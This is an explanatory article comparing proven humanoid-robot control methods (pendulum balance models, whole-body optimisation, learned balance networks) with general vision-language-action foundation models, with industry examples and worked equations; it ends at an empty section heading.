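# Humanoid robots: proven control now or general foundation models for later

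## What controls a humanoid robot, and what its maker must choose

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped like the human body, usually with a torso, two arms and two legs. Companies that make them include Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Figure and Tesla in the United States, and UBTECH and Unitree in China. The shape is appealing because warehouses, factories and kitchens already suit the human body. A robot with similar reach and gait could in principle work there without costly changes to the building, and could move from one job to another as a person does.

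What a humanoid robot can do depends largely on its control software. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), points out that today's machines are already very capable when a person operates them remotely. Makers therefore have to decide how much to rely on proven control methods and how much on general AI models, which promise a much wider range of jobs but fail more often.

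### The five jobs of the software

To pick a box off a warehouse shelf and carry it to a conveyor, for example, a robot must first sense the box and its own posture. Cameras in its head supply images, and sensors in its joints measure the angle of each limb. Some hands also have touch sensors. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the fingertip sensors of one recent robot register a force of three grams. The software must use these readings to estimate where the box is, which way it faces and how the robot itself is standing.

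Next, the robot must decide which boxes to move, in what order, and what to do if the conveyor is full. If the job never varies, a programmer can make these decisions in advance with a state machine, a fixed list of steps with a rule for going from each step to the next.

Planning the movement means finding a path for the hands and the rest of the body that reaches the box without hitting the shelf. For a robot arm on a fixed base, this problem is well understood. The user gives the position that the hand should reach, and simple algorithms have worked out the rest for decades, as Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* explains. Legs make planning harder because the physics of a leg differ between swinging and pushing against the ground. Many developers therefore assume that the feet stay planted while the hands work. This lets them treat the humanoid as a fixed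 arm, but it shortens the robot's reach and makes it respond less well to a shove.

The robot must also keep its balance. As soon as it takes the weight of the box, its centre of mass shifts forward, and it must lean back or take a step. The software has to correct the robot's posture continuously, which in Figure's robots means a thousand times a second. An error in balance is more serious than picking the wrong box, which wastes some time, because the robot can fall on someone standing beside it.

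The last job is to turn the intended movement into an electric current for each joint's motor. The robot must control force as well as position, so that it grips the box firmly enough to hold it without crushing it. Many newer legged robots use motors whose force is nearly proportional to the current, so the robot can estimate the force by measuring the current.

Walking and using the hands interfere with each other. A step changes what the hands can reach, and a load in the hands changes where the feet should go. Traditionally, robots did the two separately. They would walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp and then walk again. Figure, which sells an alternative, calls the switching between these stages slow and brittle.

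### The methods and their names

Model-based control computes each movement from equations that describe the robot's body and its contacts. The survey *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls such methods the backbone of humanoid robotics over the past three decades. Usually, one program plans the body's motion a short time ahead, often with a simplified model, and a faster program computes what every joint must do at each instant to follow the plan. If engineers enter the weight of the box the robot is carrying, the equations give how far the robot must lean to offset it.

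A learned whole-body controller is a small neural network that keeps the robot upright and coordinates its joints. Engineers train it mostly in simulation, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the network's outputs move a simulated robot, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the network towards whatever scored well. Agility's network has fewer than a million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and gets decades of simulated practice in three or four days. Figure trained its ten-million-parameter network on more than 1,000 hours of human motion and says the network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

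Neither network chooses the task. Agility's network takes target positions for the hands and torso and moves the whole body, including the feet, to meet them. Trained controllers also differ less from model-based ones than the names suggest. The simulator runs on a model of the robot's dynamics, and Gu and colleagues remark that the trained controller could therefore be called "model-based" too.

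A robot foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on data from many tasks and then adapt to particular robots and jobs, often by fine-tuning (further training on data from one task or one robot). Agility and Figure also call their balance networks "foundation models", but those are small and have a single function, so they belong with the learned whole-body controllers.

The most important robot foundation models are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the blue box", and outputs positions for the robot's hands or joints many times a second. It is easy to confuse with a chatbot-style model that only plans. Given a picture and the instruction to clear the shelf, a planning model returns words or software commands, such as "pick up the blue box, then the grey one", which another program must turn into motion.

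Google DeepMind makes both kinds. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that breaks a job into steps, checks progress on live video, can run a web search and hands all movement to a VLA. The company also tested the planner with a person operating the robot remotely instead of a VLA, so the planner needs no motor skill of its own. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) reported that many humanoids now run on such a pair.

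The network that Boston Dynamics and the Toyota Research Institute built for the Atlas humanoid has 450 million parameters. As Boston Dynamics described it in August 2025, the network takes in images, the state of the robot's body and a sentence, and computes the next 48 actions, which cover 1.6 seconds. The robot generally carries out 24 of them before the network computes a new set.

The examples for such training come largely from teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely. Boston Dynamics' operators wear a virtual-reality headset and trackers on the chest and feet, and Atlas copies their hand movements and steps while the system records. Companies can also use teleoperation to do work as well as gather data, so a video of a robot at work proves little about its software unless the maker says whether a person was controlling it.

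Success rate is the share of attempts that a robot completes to a stated standard without human help. An intervention is any human act, on site or remote, that rescues or completes the task, and an attempt that needs one does not count as a success. Generalisation is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Figure measured it in September 2026 by having its robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the robots finished the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a model not trained on the company's dataset of human behaviour. An earlier Figure video shows a robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help, but The Decoder noted that the company published neither an error rate nor the number of attempts behind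 the footage.

Proven control is any control method that has run in working robots long enough for engineers to know how it fails and to keep the failures within bounds. More methods qualify over time, and these can include trained networks. A method based on equations does not qualify if it has only been used in the laboratory.

In a layered design, a slow general model sets goals and faster, simpler controllers carry them out. Figure's robots have three layers. The top layer interprets the scene and the instruction. In the first version of the system, it ran seven to nine times a second, according to Figure's *Helix*. The middle layer sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, and the balance network at the bottom runs 1,000 times a second. When the robot lifts the box, the top layer sets the goal, the middle layer controls the reach and the grasp, and the bottom layer makes the robot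 lean to stay on its feet.

### How the boundary of the proven has moved

In June 2015 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the US military, held the finals of a contest for disaster robots in Pomona, California. Each of the 23 teams had an hour to attempt eight tasks, including driving a car, turning a valve and climbing stairs. The robots carried their own power, and the organisers degraded the radio link to imitate a real disaster. Robohub reported that ten teams scored more than half the points. Scientific American's *Korean Robot Takes Home $2M Prize in DARPA Challenge* reported that the South Korean winner completed all eight tasks in under 45 minutes with a humanoid that could kneel onto wheels to move more steadily.

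These robots relied on hand-built equations to stay upright. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, draws on their own entry and other teams' reports to describe a common pattern, in which a simplified model handled longer-range goals and a fuller calculation handled the next instant. Human operators pointed out objects on a screen, and the software controlled walking and balance. Most of the humanoids fell, and none of the two-legged robots that fell got up unaided. On the first day people used a gantry to hoist fallen robots upright, although IEEE Spectrum reported that CHIMP, a tracked robot, got up by itself. Small departures from the practice set-up caused trouble. The winning team struggled with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had trained with, and another team's robot fell after its software misjudged the height of the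 ground by four centimetres.

Operator errors and hardware failures, not only the equations, contributed to these problems. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error, and Atkeson and colleagues' Atlas ran for only hours, or at most days, between hardware failures. Yet that same two-legged robot, under model-based control and with operators who had chosen not to hurry, got through both days of the contest without falling.

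Control of walking then shifted from simplified equations to trained networks. From 2016 lighter electric motors began to replace heavy hydraulics, and they could absorb the knocks from a trained controller's mistakes. With conventional motors "the robot just breaks", Sangbae Kim of MIT, who pioneered the new ones, told Quanta Magazine in *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). Fast graphics chips made it practical to train networks on vast numbers of simulated falls. Scott Kuindersma, who worked on Atlas at Boston Dynamics for many years, told the magazine that a trained network now handles coordination, collision avoidance and balance there, and that the old equations for the leg have "gone by the wayside". Atlas has since used this kind of control to lift a mini-fridge in a Boston Dynamics demonstration, bracing the load with its whole body. In August 2026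 humanoids beat the human records over 100, 400 and 1,500 metres, according to Gasgoo's *With Bolt's Record Broken, Why Are Humanoid Robots Still Struggling* (2026), though running does not test a robot's hands.

The turning point for controlling the hands came in 2023, when Google DeepMind introduced VLAs. Carolina Parada, the company's head of robotics, says that before then programmers had to hard-code the steps a robot might take in response to a remark such as "I'm thirsty". *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company extended its VLA to a humanoid's whole body, including the legs, though dexterity still lagged. A successor followed on 10 November, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

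Neither change has made humanoids dependable everywhere. In March 2026 Quanta Magazine asked Kuindersma and Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics whether Atlas and Digit, Agility's humanoid, could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Hurst. Kuindersma said, "I don't think it's totally solved." Their answers deserve some weight because both men have inside knowledge of these robots, and Hurst's company has reason to speak well of its product.

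Walking on level floors is well within reach of current methods, but opening any door the robot meets is not. A humanoid can probably manage one particular staircase or door after its engineers have prepared for it. An unfamiliar door is harder because no camera can measure in advance how much force is needed to open it, and most trained networks learn where the limbs should go but not how hard they should press. Moving slowly hides the problem, which is partly why Atlas handles car parts far more slowly than it dances.

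### The choice

A maker must choose which jobs to sell its robots for. Most have started with narrow ones: Digit carries totes in warehouses, and Figure's robots have worked on assembly lines, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. Agility intends to expand from factories and warehouses to hotels and homes, according to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*.

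The job largely determines which layers the maker can engineer by hand. If every box is the same size and stands on the same rack, a state machine and a few tested grasps may be enough, and engineers can check each step. If the customer wants a robot that can tidy any kitchen, no programmer can list the contents beforehand, so a broadly trained model has to do much of the sensing, deciding and planning. The robot needs reliable balance in either case.

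A maker that wants a general model can train one, license one or wait. Figure trains its own, and Boston Dynamics shares the work with the Toyota Research Institute. Google DeepMind offers its planning model to outside developers and has shown it directing Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid. Waiting saves money, but a rival may meanwhile collect data that the maker will lack.

There are three positions on these decisions. The first is to sell proven control now, in jobs narrow enough for it, and adopt general models once they have a track record. The second is to build on foundation models from the start, on the grounds that engineering one job at a time will never produce a general machine. Boston Dynamics calls generalist AI "the most viable path" to the skills that useful humanoids need. The third is to combine the two, with a general model setting the goals and controllers that engineers already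 trust carrying them out. A company can fit more than one position. For example, the learned network on Boston Dynamics' Atlas in 2025 sent its commands through the same interface as the human teleoperators, whose system relied on a model-based controller.

The disagreement is partly about how often general models succeed in careful tests and how humanoids have fared in paid work. It is also about data. Tedrake argues for collecting data on a large scale and training large models on it, while Frank Park, who wrote the textbook *Modern Robotics*, thinks the VLA approach is "doomed to fail" because it does not make physics learnable at the foundation. Cost is another point of division, since hand engineering has to start again for many new jobs, while a general model requires heavy spending before the first sale. Safety approval is also at issue, because a maker must convince others that a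 network with millions of parameters will not drop a load on someone. Estimates of timing differ by years. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, spoke in March 2025 of "a few-years-away problem". Six months later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years off.

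## The case for selling proven control now

Supporters of this position want humanoids in paid work as soon as existing methods can do one job well. General models can come later, and by then the working robots will have recorded data for training them.

The best-known advocate is Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, Goldberg (2025) advocates "good old-fashioned engineering", which he describes as "modularity, metrics, and step-by-step algorithms based on geometry and physics". Engineers split the problem into modules, such as one that locates a package and one that plans the arm's path, so they can test, repair or replace each one separately.

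Goldberg accepts that large models trained to turn camera images into motion will eventually surpass this kind of engineering, but he thinks robotics is so short of data (he puts the gap at 100,000 years' worth) that the wait will be long. He therefore wants makers to build a robot that does one job well enough to sell, and to collect data while it works. In an interview with The Robot Report, *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he ruled out humanoid surgeons and butlers even within ten years.

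Goldberg's example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded that makes package-sorting machines. Over four years, the machines have sorted more than 100 million packages and recorded 22 years' worth of robot data. They still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person then helps. Customers evidently accept a fault that is frequent but minor and expected. Goldberg has a commercial interest in the argument, and Ambi's record applies only partly to humanoids because a sorting machine doesn't have to keep its balance. Ambi's machines also combine engineered modules with learned ones. Goldberg is arguing about what to rely on first, not against learning itself.

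Agility Robotics comes closest to this position among humanoid makers. Its chief executive, Peggy Johnson, told the investor Bruce Leak in *QA8* (Leak, 2024) that "we didn't rely on AI to deploy Digit originally", although the company had used reinforcement learning since about 2020. She also told him she would rather go deep with a few customers than broad with many. She later said in Mobile World Live's *Agility Robotics bets on Digit to transform workforce* that robot foundation models were "still in their infancy". Damion Shelton, a co-founder, added a safety argument in his *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness* to the US Senate (Shelton, 2026), calling experience in controlled environments "the fastest and most responsible path" to general-purpose automation.

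### Balance as an equation

The oldest of the proven methods treats a walking robot as an upside-down pendulum. Engineers imagine its whole mass at one point, the centre of mass, on top of a weightless leg. If that point stays at a constant height, its horizontal motion follows a short equation:

acceleration = (g/z)(x − p)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), z is the height of the centre of mass and x is its horizontal position. The term p is the point on the ground where the combined force from the floor acts, and it always lies within the area the feet cover. The robot does not accelerate when its centre of mass is directly above p, but gravity tips it forward when the centre of mass is ahead of p.

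With the centre of mass at a height z of 0.9 metres, g/z is 10.9 s⁻². An offset of one centimetre then produces an acceleration of only 0.11 m/s², but the acceleration increases with the offset, so the error grows exponentially. *Phase-based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Humanoid Walking Stabilization* (2025) derives the time constant as the square root of z/g, which is 0.30 seconds at this height. The offset therefore doubles every 0.21 seconds. One centimetre becomes two after 0.2 seconds, four after 0.4 and ten after 0.7, by which time the robot's centre of mass is over its toes.

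Strictly, the quantity that doubles is the position x plus 0.30 times the velocity. This sum is called the capture point, and *Koopman DCM* (2026) describes it as the place where the robot should step to come to a stop. If a shove sets a standing robot moving at 0.5 metres per second, its capture point jumps to 15 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass. If its toes reach only 10 centimetres ahead, pressing down with them cannot stop the fall, and the robot has to step. By the same calculation, the hardest shove this robot can absorb without stepping is one that sets it moving at 0.33 metres per second.

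The calculation can also include loads. When a 64-kilogram robot holds a 16-kilogram tote 60 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre moves forward by 12 centimetres, so the robot must lean back as it lifts.

This simplicity depends on assuming that the centre of mass stays at one height, which is untrue on stairs, and that the body's angular momentum stays constant, which rules out swinging the arms to recover balance. Honda's ASIMO and other early humanoids walked cautiously within these limits.

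### Planning steps and choosing torques

A walking robot must also plan its steps ahead of time. In model predictive control, a program uses the pendulum equation to predict the next second or so of motion and searches for the foot placements and pressure points that keep the robot closest to its intended path while keeping the capture point within reach. The robot carries out only the beginning of that plan before the program reads the sensors again and computes a new one. This happens many times a second, so the plan adjusts almost at once to a shove or a misjudged step. Some versions can also change the timing of a step, which lets a falling robot put its foot down sooner.

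The pendulum plan contains nothing about knees or elbows. For those, engineers need the full equations of motion, which in words are:

mass × acceleration + effects of gravity and motion = joint torques + contact forces

*Modeling and Control of Legged Robots* sets out N + 6 equations of motion for a robot with N joints. The extra six describe the position and orientation of the whole body, which no motor acts on directly. A humanoid can shift its body only by pushing on something, usually the floor. A robot arm bolted to a bench does not have this problem.

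Whole-body optimisation solves these equations hundreds or thousands of times a second. The program computes the joint torques and contact forces that best match the plan within physical limits. No motor may exceed its maximum torque, no joint may bend too far, and the feet can push on the floor but not pull on it. Friction also limits the sideways force. If a foot carries 400 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.6, the floor can supply at most 240 newtons sideways. When the plan calls for 300, the program limits the force to 240 and slows the movement so that the foot doesn't slip. Engineers also rank the goals so that keeping balance takes priority over placing the hands accurately.

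*A Benchmarking of DCM Based Architectures* (2019) arranges these methods in three layers, with a path planner at the top, the pendulum model in the middle and whole-body optimisation at the bottom. Agility Robotics used a similar arrangement on Digit. A simplified model on the robot's own computer chose where to place each foot, and a fuller model calculated the torques to get it there, according to the company's *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap With NVIDIA Isaac Lab*. The company calls the method "incredibly powerful" but notes that its engineers had to list every relevant detail of the physics, including floor friction and joint sensor errors.

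### Controlling force, and writing the script

When a hand touches something, a controller that aims only for a position can push far too hard. Impedance control avoids this by making the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its target:

force = K × (target position − actual position) + D × (target velocity − actual velocity)

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, and D is the strength of the damper, which stops the arm from bouncing. Roboticists have used the idea for more than 40 years. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, gave Quanta Magazine the example of a robot writing on a whiteboard, where the arm acts like a soft spring towards the board and a stiff one along it. With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre towards the board, an error of one centimetre in the board's estimated position changes the force on the pen by two newtons. At 5,000 newtons per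 metre, the same error changes the force by 50 newtons, enough to crush the tip.

But someone has to choose those values. Kuindersma added that the classical methods need a lot of knowledge about the robot, its surroundings and the task. A setting that suits a rigid plastic tote may be wrong for a cardboard box.

A scripted task sequence, or state machine, sets the order of the robot's movements. Digit's main job for the logistics company GXO, at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, suits a script. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026), Digit lifts totes from wheeled mobile robots and places them on conveyors, while Agility's fleet software coordinates the handover. A script for this job might have Digit walk to a marked spot, find the tote, grip it, confirm from the force on its hands that it is holding the weight, check that the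 conveyor is clear and put the tote down. Much of the work of writing a script goes into the branches that handle failures. For instance, if the hands register no weight, the robot might let go, step back and look again, then call a person after a second failed attempt.

Scripts can also direct learned components. At an NVIDIA conference in March 2025, Agility Robotics showed Digit shopping for groceries. A trained vision system located the items, a state machine managed the sequence of steps, and a learned network moved the body.

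### Why learned balance now belongs here

That network is a learned whole-body controller, like the one that now balances Atlas. Such controllers count as proven because they have been used and tested and do a narrow job, even though nobody can read their rules. Agility has put them to work in warehouses and factories, according to NVIDIA, which supplies the simulation software.

Training starts with a simulated copy of the robot, including its masses, joints and motors. Engineers train a network to control this copy over millions of attempts in slightly different simulated worlds, where the floor may be more slippery or something may push the robot. A network that can control the robot in all these worlds has a fair chance of controlling it in the real one, even though no simulation matches the real world exactly.

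Agility also varies the task by drawing hand positions and angles at random from the robot's entire reachable space and joining them with movements at random speeds. It scores the network on how closely the hands follow. Many developers train on recordings of human movement, which show hands in front of the chest often but at the edges of the robot's reach rarely. Agility also trains the network to go to a position and stay there, while most research on legged robots trains for a speed and direction. So if someone shoves Digit, it can return to its place at the shelf without a correction from a higher-level program.

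Agility's early networks walked well in simulation but slipped and slid on the real robot. Each step brings a toe plate down on the floor, and tiny differences in the landing can determine whether the foot grips. The engineers could have added a penalty for each unwanted behavior, but Pras Velagapudi, the company's chief technology officer, compares such fixes to duct tape. As they accumulate, the controller becomes hard to understand and behaves unpredictably when someone adds another.

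Velagapudi's team instead spent six months finding out why the simulated toes behaved differently from the real ones. They found errors in the collision shapes, in how energy passed through the motors and transmissions, and in the calculations for the rods that drive the foot. Correcting these errors let them replace many penalties with a few rewards for things like low energy use and symmetrical movement. Agility reports that training made a big difference in recovery from stumbles. Engineers would struggle to write equations for these cases because the robot's sensors may not distinguish a slipping foot from one that has caught on something.

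Simulation has helped robots much less with handling objects. Goldberg agrees that it works well for walking and even backflips, but handling objects depends on small deformations and on friction that varies with microscopic features of a surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A maker can therefore treat learned balance as proven without assuming that learned manipulation is too.

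Learned balance comes with weaker guarantees. With the pendulum model, engineers could use simple arithmetic to find the hardest shove the robot could absorb, and an optimisation program keeps the torques it commands within the limits it is given. No such formula exists for a trained network, so engineers estimate its limits by shoving simulated and real robots many times, and can miss a rare combination of conditions that makes it fall. Jonathan Hurst of Agility recalls a warning from Gill Pratt, who ran the DARPA contest, that engineers might use AI to make robots walk before they understood how walking works. "In a lot of ways, we're kind of doing that," Hurst told Quanta Magazine. Pratt remembers the conversation differently and denies that he was worried.

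Using a trained network means giving up some mathematical guarantees, but the loss is smaller than it sounds, because a proof about a pendulum applies to a robot only as far as the robot resembles one. The equations also offer no firm guarantee on a wet floor with unknown friction. Makers can put fixed limits on the torque and speed that a trained network commands, though a torque limit will not prevent a fall.

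### What a maker gains by selling now

Proven control is attractive mainly because engineers know roughly which conditions make it fail and can choose a site where those conditions are rare. They can insist on a dry floor, standard totes and shelves at known heights. They can also measure the floor's height beforehand so that the robot does not misjudge it, as one did at the DARPA finals.

In Tech Briefs' *From Simulation to Shop Floor*, Velagapudi says that logistics and manufacturing firms often regard a 99% success rate as a failure. A robot that moves 2,000 totes in a shift would need help 20 times at 99%, twice at 99.9%, and once every five shifts at 99.99%. Velagapudi wants Digit to be as predictable as "a traditional piece of industrial equipment", but it may not have reached that standard yet. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that Agility claims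 about 98% accuracy "while on-task" at GXO, and that no maker publishes the share of tasks that need a person. Proven methods make high reliability easier to reach in a narrow job, but the public figures do not show that humanoids have reached it.

Faults are also easier to trace in a modular system. If a robot drops a tote, an engineer may find from the logs that the vision module placed the handle two centimetres too far left, or that the grip was too weak. The engineer can then correct that module and rerun its existing tests. Melonee Wise, then Agility's product chief, argued in DCVC's *Agility Robotics* that improving a site's output depends on "understanding why Digit did something". Modularity helps less when a learned network controls balance. Engineers can establish that the network caused a fall, but to fix the fault they usually have to change the training and retest the whole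 network.

Proven control also needs little computing power. Even running a thousand times a second, a balance network with a million parameters needs roughly a billion multiplications a second, which an ordinary processor can handle easily. This matters because a humanoid carries its own battery, and Electronics360's *Why most humanoid robots lack AI stacks* (2026) lists heat and power consumption among the reasons engineers keep to classical methods. Sending urgent work to a data centre is risky. *Reliability Engineering for Hybrid Robot-Cloud Systems* (2026), by Agility engineers Bogle and Corpuz, describes a robot as a machine with limited computing on unreliable WiFi. Low computing needs matter less for slow decisions, such as which tote to move next, because a robot can stand still while it waits for an answer.

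Early revenue has the least support of any part of the argument so far. Agility had net sales of $1.8 million and an operating loss of $140 million in 2025 (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). It plans to rent out its next model for about $8,500 a month. At that price, $1.8 million would rent only about 18 robots for a year. Nexithon Technologies put revenue for the first half of 2026 at $174,362. Agility also advertises more than $300 million in orders, but GeekWire found that these come from a single contract for 1,000 robots and depend on the company meeting milestones.

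Existing customers have given better signs. *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses* (Peachey, 2026) reports that GXO agreed in October 2026 to put Digit in two more American warehouses. GXO had watched the robot work for two years before ordering more, so it presumably sees some value in it, although Nexithon Technologies cites GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, as saying that humanoids have yet to earn the company a return. It is hard to tell whether makers that bet on general models do any better. Crowe notes that Figure, Apptronik and other American rivals are still private and have not disclosed their finances.

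### Does a narrow job need a humanoid?

A conveyor or a robot arm on a fixed base can move identical totes between two fixed points faster than a walking robot, and it cannot fall over. In 2024, Leak asked Johnson why a customer would not prefer wheels or a special-purpose machine. Johnson answered that Digit can go where people go, including up stairs and over uneven ground, and can reach a high shelf from a narrow aisle, where a wheeled robot would need a wide base to avoid tipping.

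Her point about the aisle is physically sound, but stairs have little to do with the job at GXO, where wheeled robots bring the totes to Digit. The floor there must already suit wheels. Digit also cannot yet go wherever people go. Velagapudi said that as of July 2026, every humanoid still worked in a guarded cell away from people. Legs offer much less advantage over a fixed arm inside such a cell.

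Agility's better reply is that the robot need not stay in one job. Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) concedes that arms and mobile robots are "highly effective at a single, specialized task", but says a humanoid can do several tasks in the same workflow. It reports that Digit has both loaded a conveyor and stacked totes on the floor at GXO. NVIDIA adds that rebuilding a site for fixed automation is "costly and slow". If a warehouse has three jobs that each take a few hours a day, one slower humanoid could move between the jobs, while three fixed machines would stand idle most of the time. A humanoid would also suit a warehouse whose layout changes every season. However, both of Digit's reported tasks involve totes, so they are weak evidence of versatility.

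Customers do seem to want robots that can handle a range of tasks. Brady (2026), in *Better robot hands, not Olympic-level humanoids, are what businesses really need*, reported that GXO was running pilots with five humanoid suppliers, and that Kelleher's ideal robot could unload a truck and sort lipstick. Some of the robots in those pilots have wheels instead of legs. Agility is not committed to the human shape either. O'Brien (2026), in *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet*, reported that Digit has birdlike legs and grippers for hands, and that Hurst told investors "we’ve never set out to build a machine that looks like a person".

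But versatility is expensive if engineers have to program every job by hand. Before modern AI, Shelton told the Senate, a skilled engineer needed "many months" to develop a new application for Digit. Walking, balance and the fleet software carry over from one job to the next, but engineers have to redo most of the grasps, stiffness settings, checks and failure branches. Each new job therefore needs its own round of engineering, yet a humanoid limited to one job has to compete with cheaper machines.

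Agility's solution is to gradually use learning for more of its new skills. Its engineers write some skills by hand and train others on demonstrations by human operators, then refine them in simulation. Much of the training data comes from test cells in Agility's offices that copy customers' sites and recreate situations from the logs of working robots. Velagapudi expects a growing share to come directly from those logs. The plan works only if data from the early jobs is useful for different ones, but a robot that moves totes all day mostly produces data about moving totes.

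## The case for building on general foundation models

Supporters of foundation models want to change the method altogether because each new job takes months of programming. Figure argues that teaching a robot a single new behaviour takes either hours of manual programming by experts or thousands of demonstrations, and that neither is practical in a home full of toys, clothes and glassware. Russ Tedrake, who led research on these models at the Toyota Research Institute before starting his own company, said that earlier ways of programming humanoids "simply could not scale" to the variety of tasks people want from them.

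Supporters of general models expect robotics to follow the path of language software, where one model trained on broad text replaced separate programs for translating, summarising and answering questions. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues attribute that success to recombination, meaning that a language model can combine a fact from one part of its training with a file format from another. They want robots to do the same with skills and objects. Their employer, Physical Intelligence, develops models that control many kinds of robot.

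Physical Intelligence accepts in *π0.5* (2025) that methods with weak generalisation can be very successful in a setting such as a warehouse, where the robot never leaves one building and the objects are known in advance. It argues that homes, shops and hospitals do not meet these conditions.

Tedrake also rejects Ken Goldberg's estimate that robots are 100,000 years short of data. In Automated's *Russ Tedrake on Why Physical AI May Finally Be Different* (2026), he points out that a robot model does not start from nothing. Given a photograph of a robot and a line of text, a current video generator will produce a fairly convincing video of that robot doing a dexterous task. Tedrake concludes that the generator already contains much of the necessary common sense, and that robot data only has to "build a bridge" from there to movement. That may take more robot data than he suggests, because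 a convincing video can get the forces wrong.

### From a picture to a movement

π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, shows how a VLA works. It has about five billion parameters. Suppose someone tells the robot to clean a bedroom.

The model first turns its inputs into tokens, which are short lists of numbers. A vision encoder does this for up to four camera views and a few frames from the previous seconds. The words of the instruction and the robot's joint angles become tokens too.

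The tokens then pass through the backbone, a network of four billion parameters that Google originally trained on images and text. It relates the tokens to one another, so that the word "pillow" is linked to the part of the picture that shows the pillow. Physical Intelligence's models can also produce short text at this stage, such as "pick up the pillow", to break a long job into steps.

A smaller network, the action expert, uses the backbone's internal results to compute an action chunk, which is a short sequence of future joint positions. In π0.7 a chunk has 50 steps, which cover one second on most of the company's robots. A simple controller then drives the motors towards each position in turn.

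Predicting movements in chunks reduces the build-up of small errors that occurs when a network predicts one instant at a time. It also compensates for the slowness of a large model. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model ran its backbone in a data centre and took about a quarter of a second to get from image to movement, yet the robot still received 50 commands a second.

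π0.7 normally carries out 15 or 25 steps of a chunk before switching to a new one. If the robot waited for each new chunk it would pause, and if the new chunk began with a different motion it would jerk. A technique called real-time chunking computes the next chunk while the current one is running. It holds fixed the steps that the robot will have completed by then and fills in the rest to join smoothly.

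The robot is therefore always acting on slightly old camera images. That hardly matters when folding a towel, but a humanoid that starts to fall has to react much sooner, so it still needs a fast balance controller underneath the VLA.

### How noise becomes a movement

The first vision-language-action model, Google DeepMind's RT-2, output its actions as text tokens, one after another. Its largest version produced only one to three actions a second. Most leading systems now generate a whole chunk of actions at once from random numbers, using diffusion or a related method called flow matching.

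Starting from random numbers is useful because there is often more than one good way to move. Suppose a vase stands in front of a mug, and some operators reached around the vase to the left and others to the right. A network trained to give the single answer closest to all the demonstrations would aim between the two paths and hit the vase. If the network starts from random numbers, some starting points lead to a complete movement around the left and others to a complete movement around the right.

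To train a flow-matching model, the program takes a recorded movement and mixes it with noise:

A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε

It then adjusts the network to make this quantity, the training loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(A_τ, τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

A is the recorded action chunk, written as a list of numbers, and ε is a list of random numbers of the same length. The number τ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the mixture A_τ, which is pure noise when τ is 0 and the recorded movement when τ is 1. The observation o contains the images, the instruction and the joint angles. The network's output is v_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. The network should output A − ε, the direction straight from the noise to the recorded movement. The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared errors over the list, and E means the average over many recordings, random draws and values of τ.

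For example, if one number in the chunk has a recorded value of 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The network receives −0.1 and the observation, and training pushes its output towards the correct answer, 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2.

A working robot has no recorded movement to follow, so the program starts from fresh random noise. It gets a direction from the network, moves part of the way in that direction, and repeats. π0.7 takes five such steps. If the value starts at −0.4 and the direction stays at 1.2, each step adds a fifth of 1.2, or 0.24, and the value goes to −0.16, 0.08, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.8. In practice the direction changes a little at each step as the half-formed movement shifts toward one side of the vase.

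Diffusion differs mainly in that the network estimates the noise in the mixture, and the program removes some of that noise at each step. Neither technique is essential to a VLA. The first version of Figure's Helix learned to predict the movement directly, with an ordinary regression loss.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and practice

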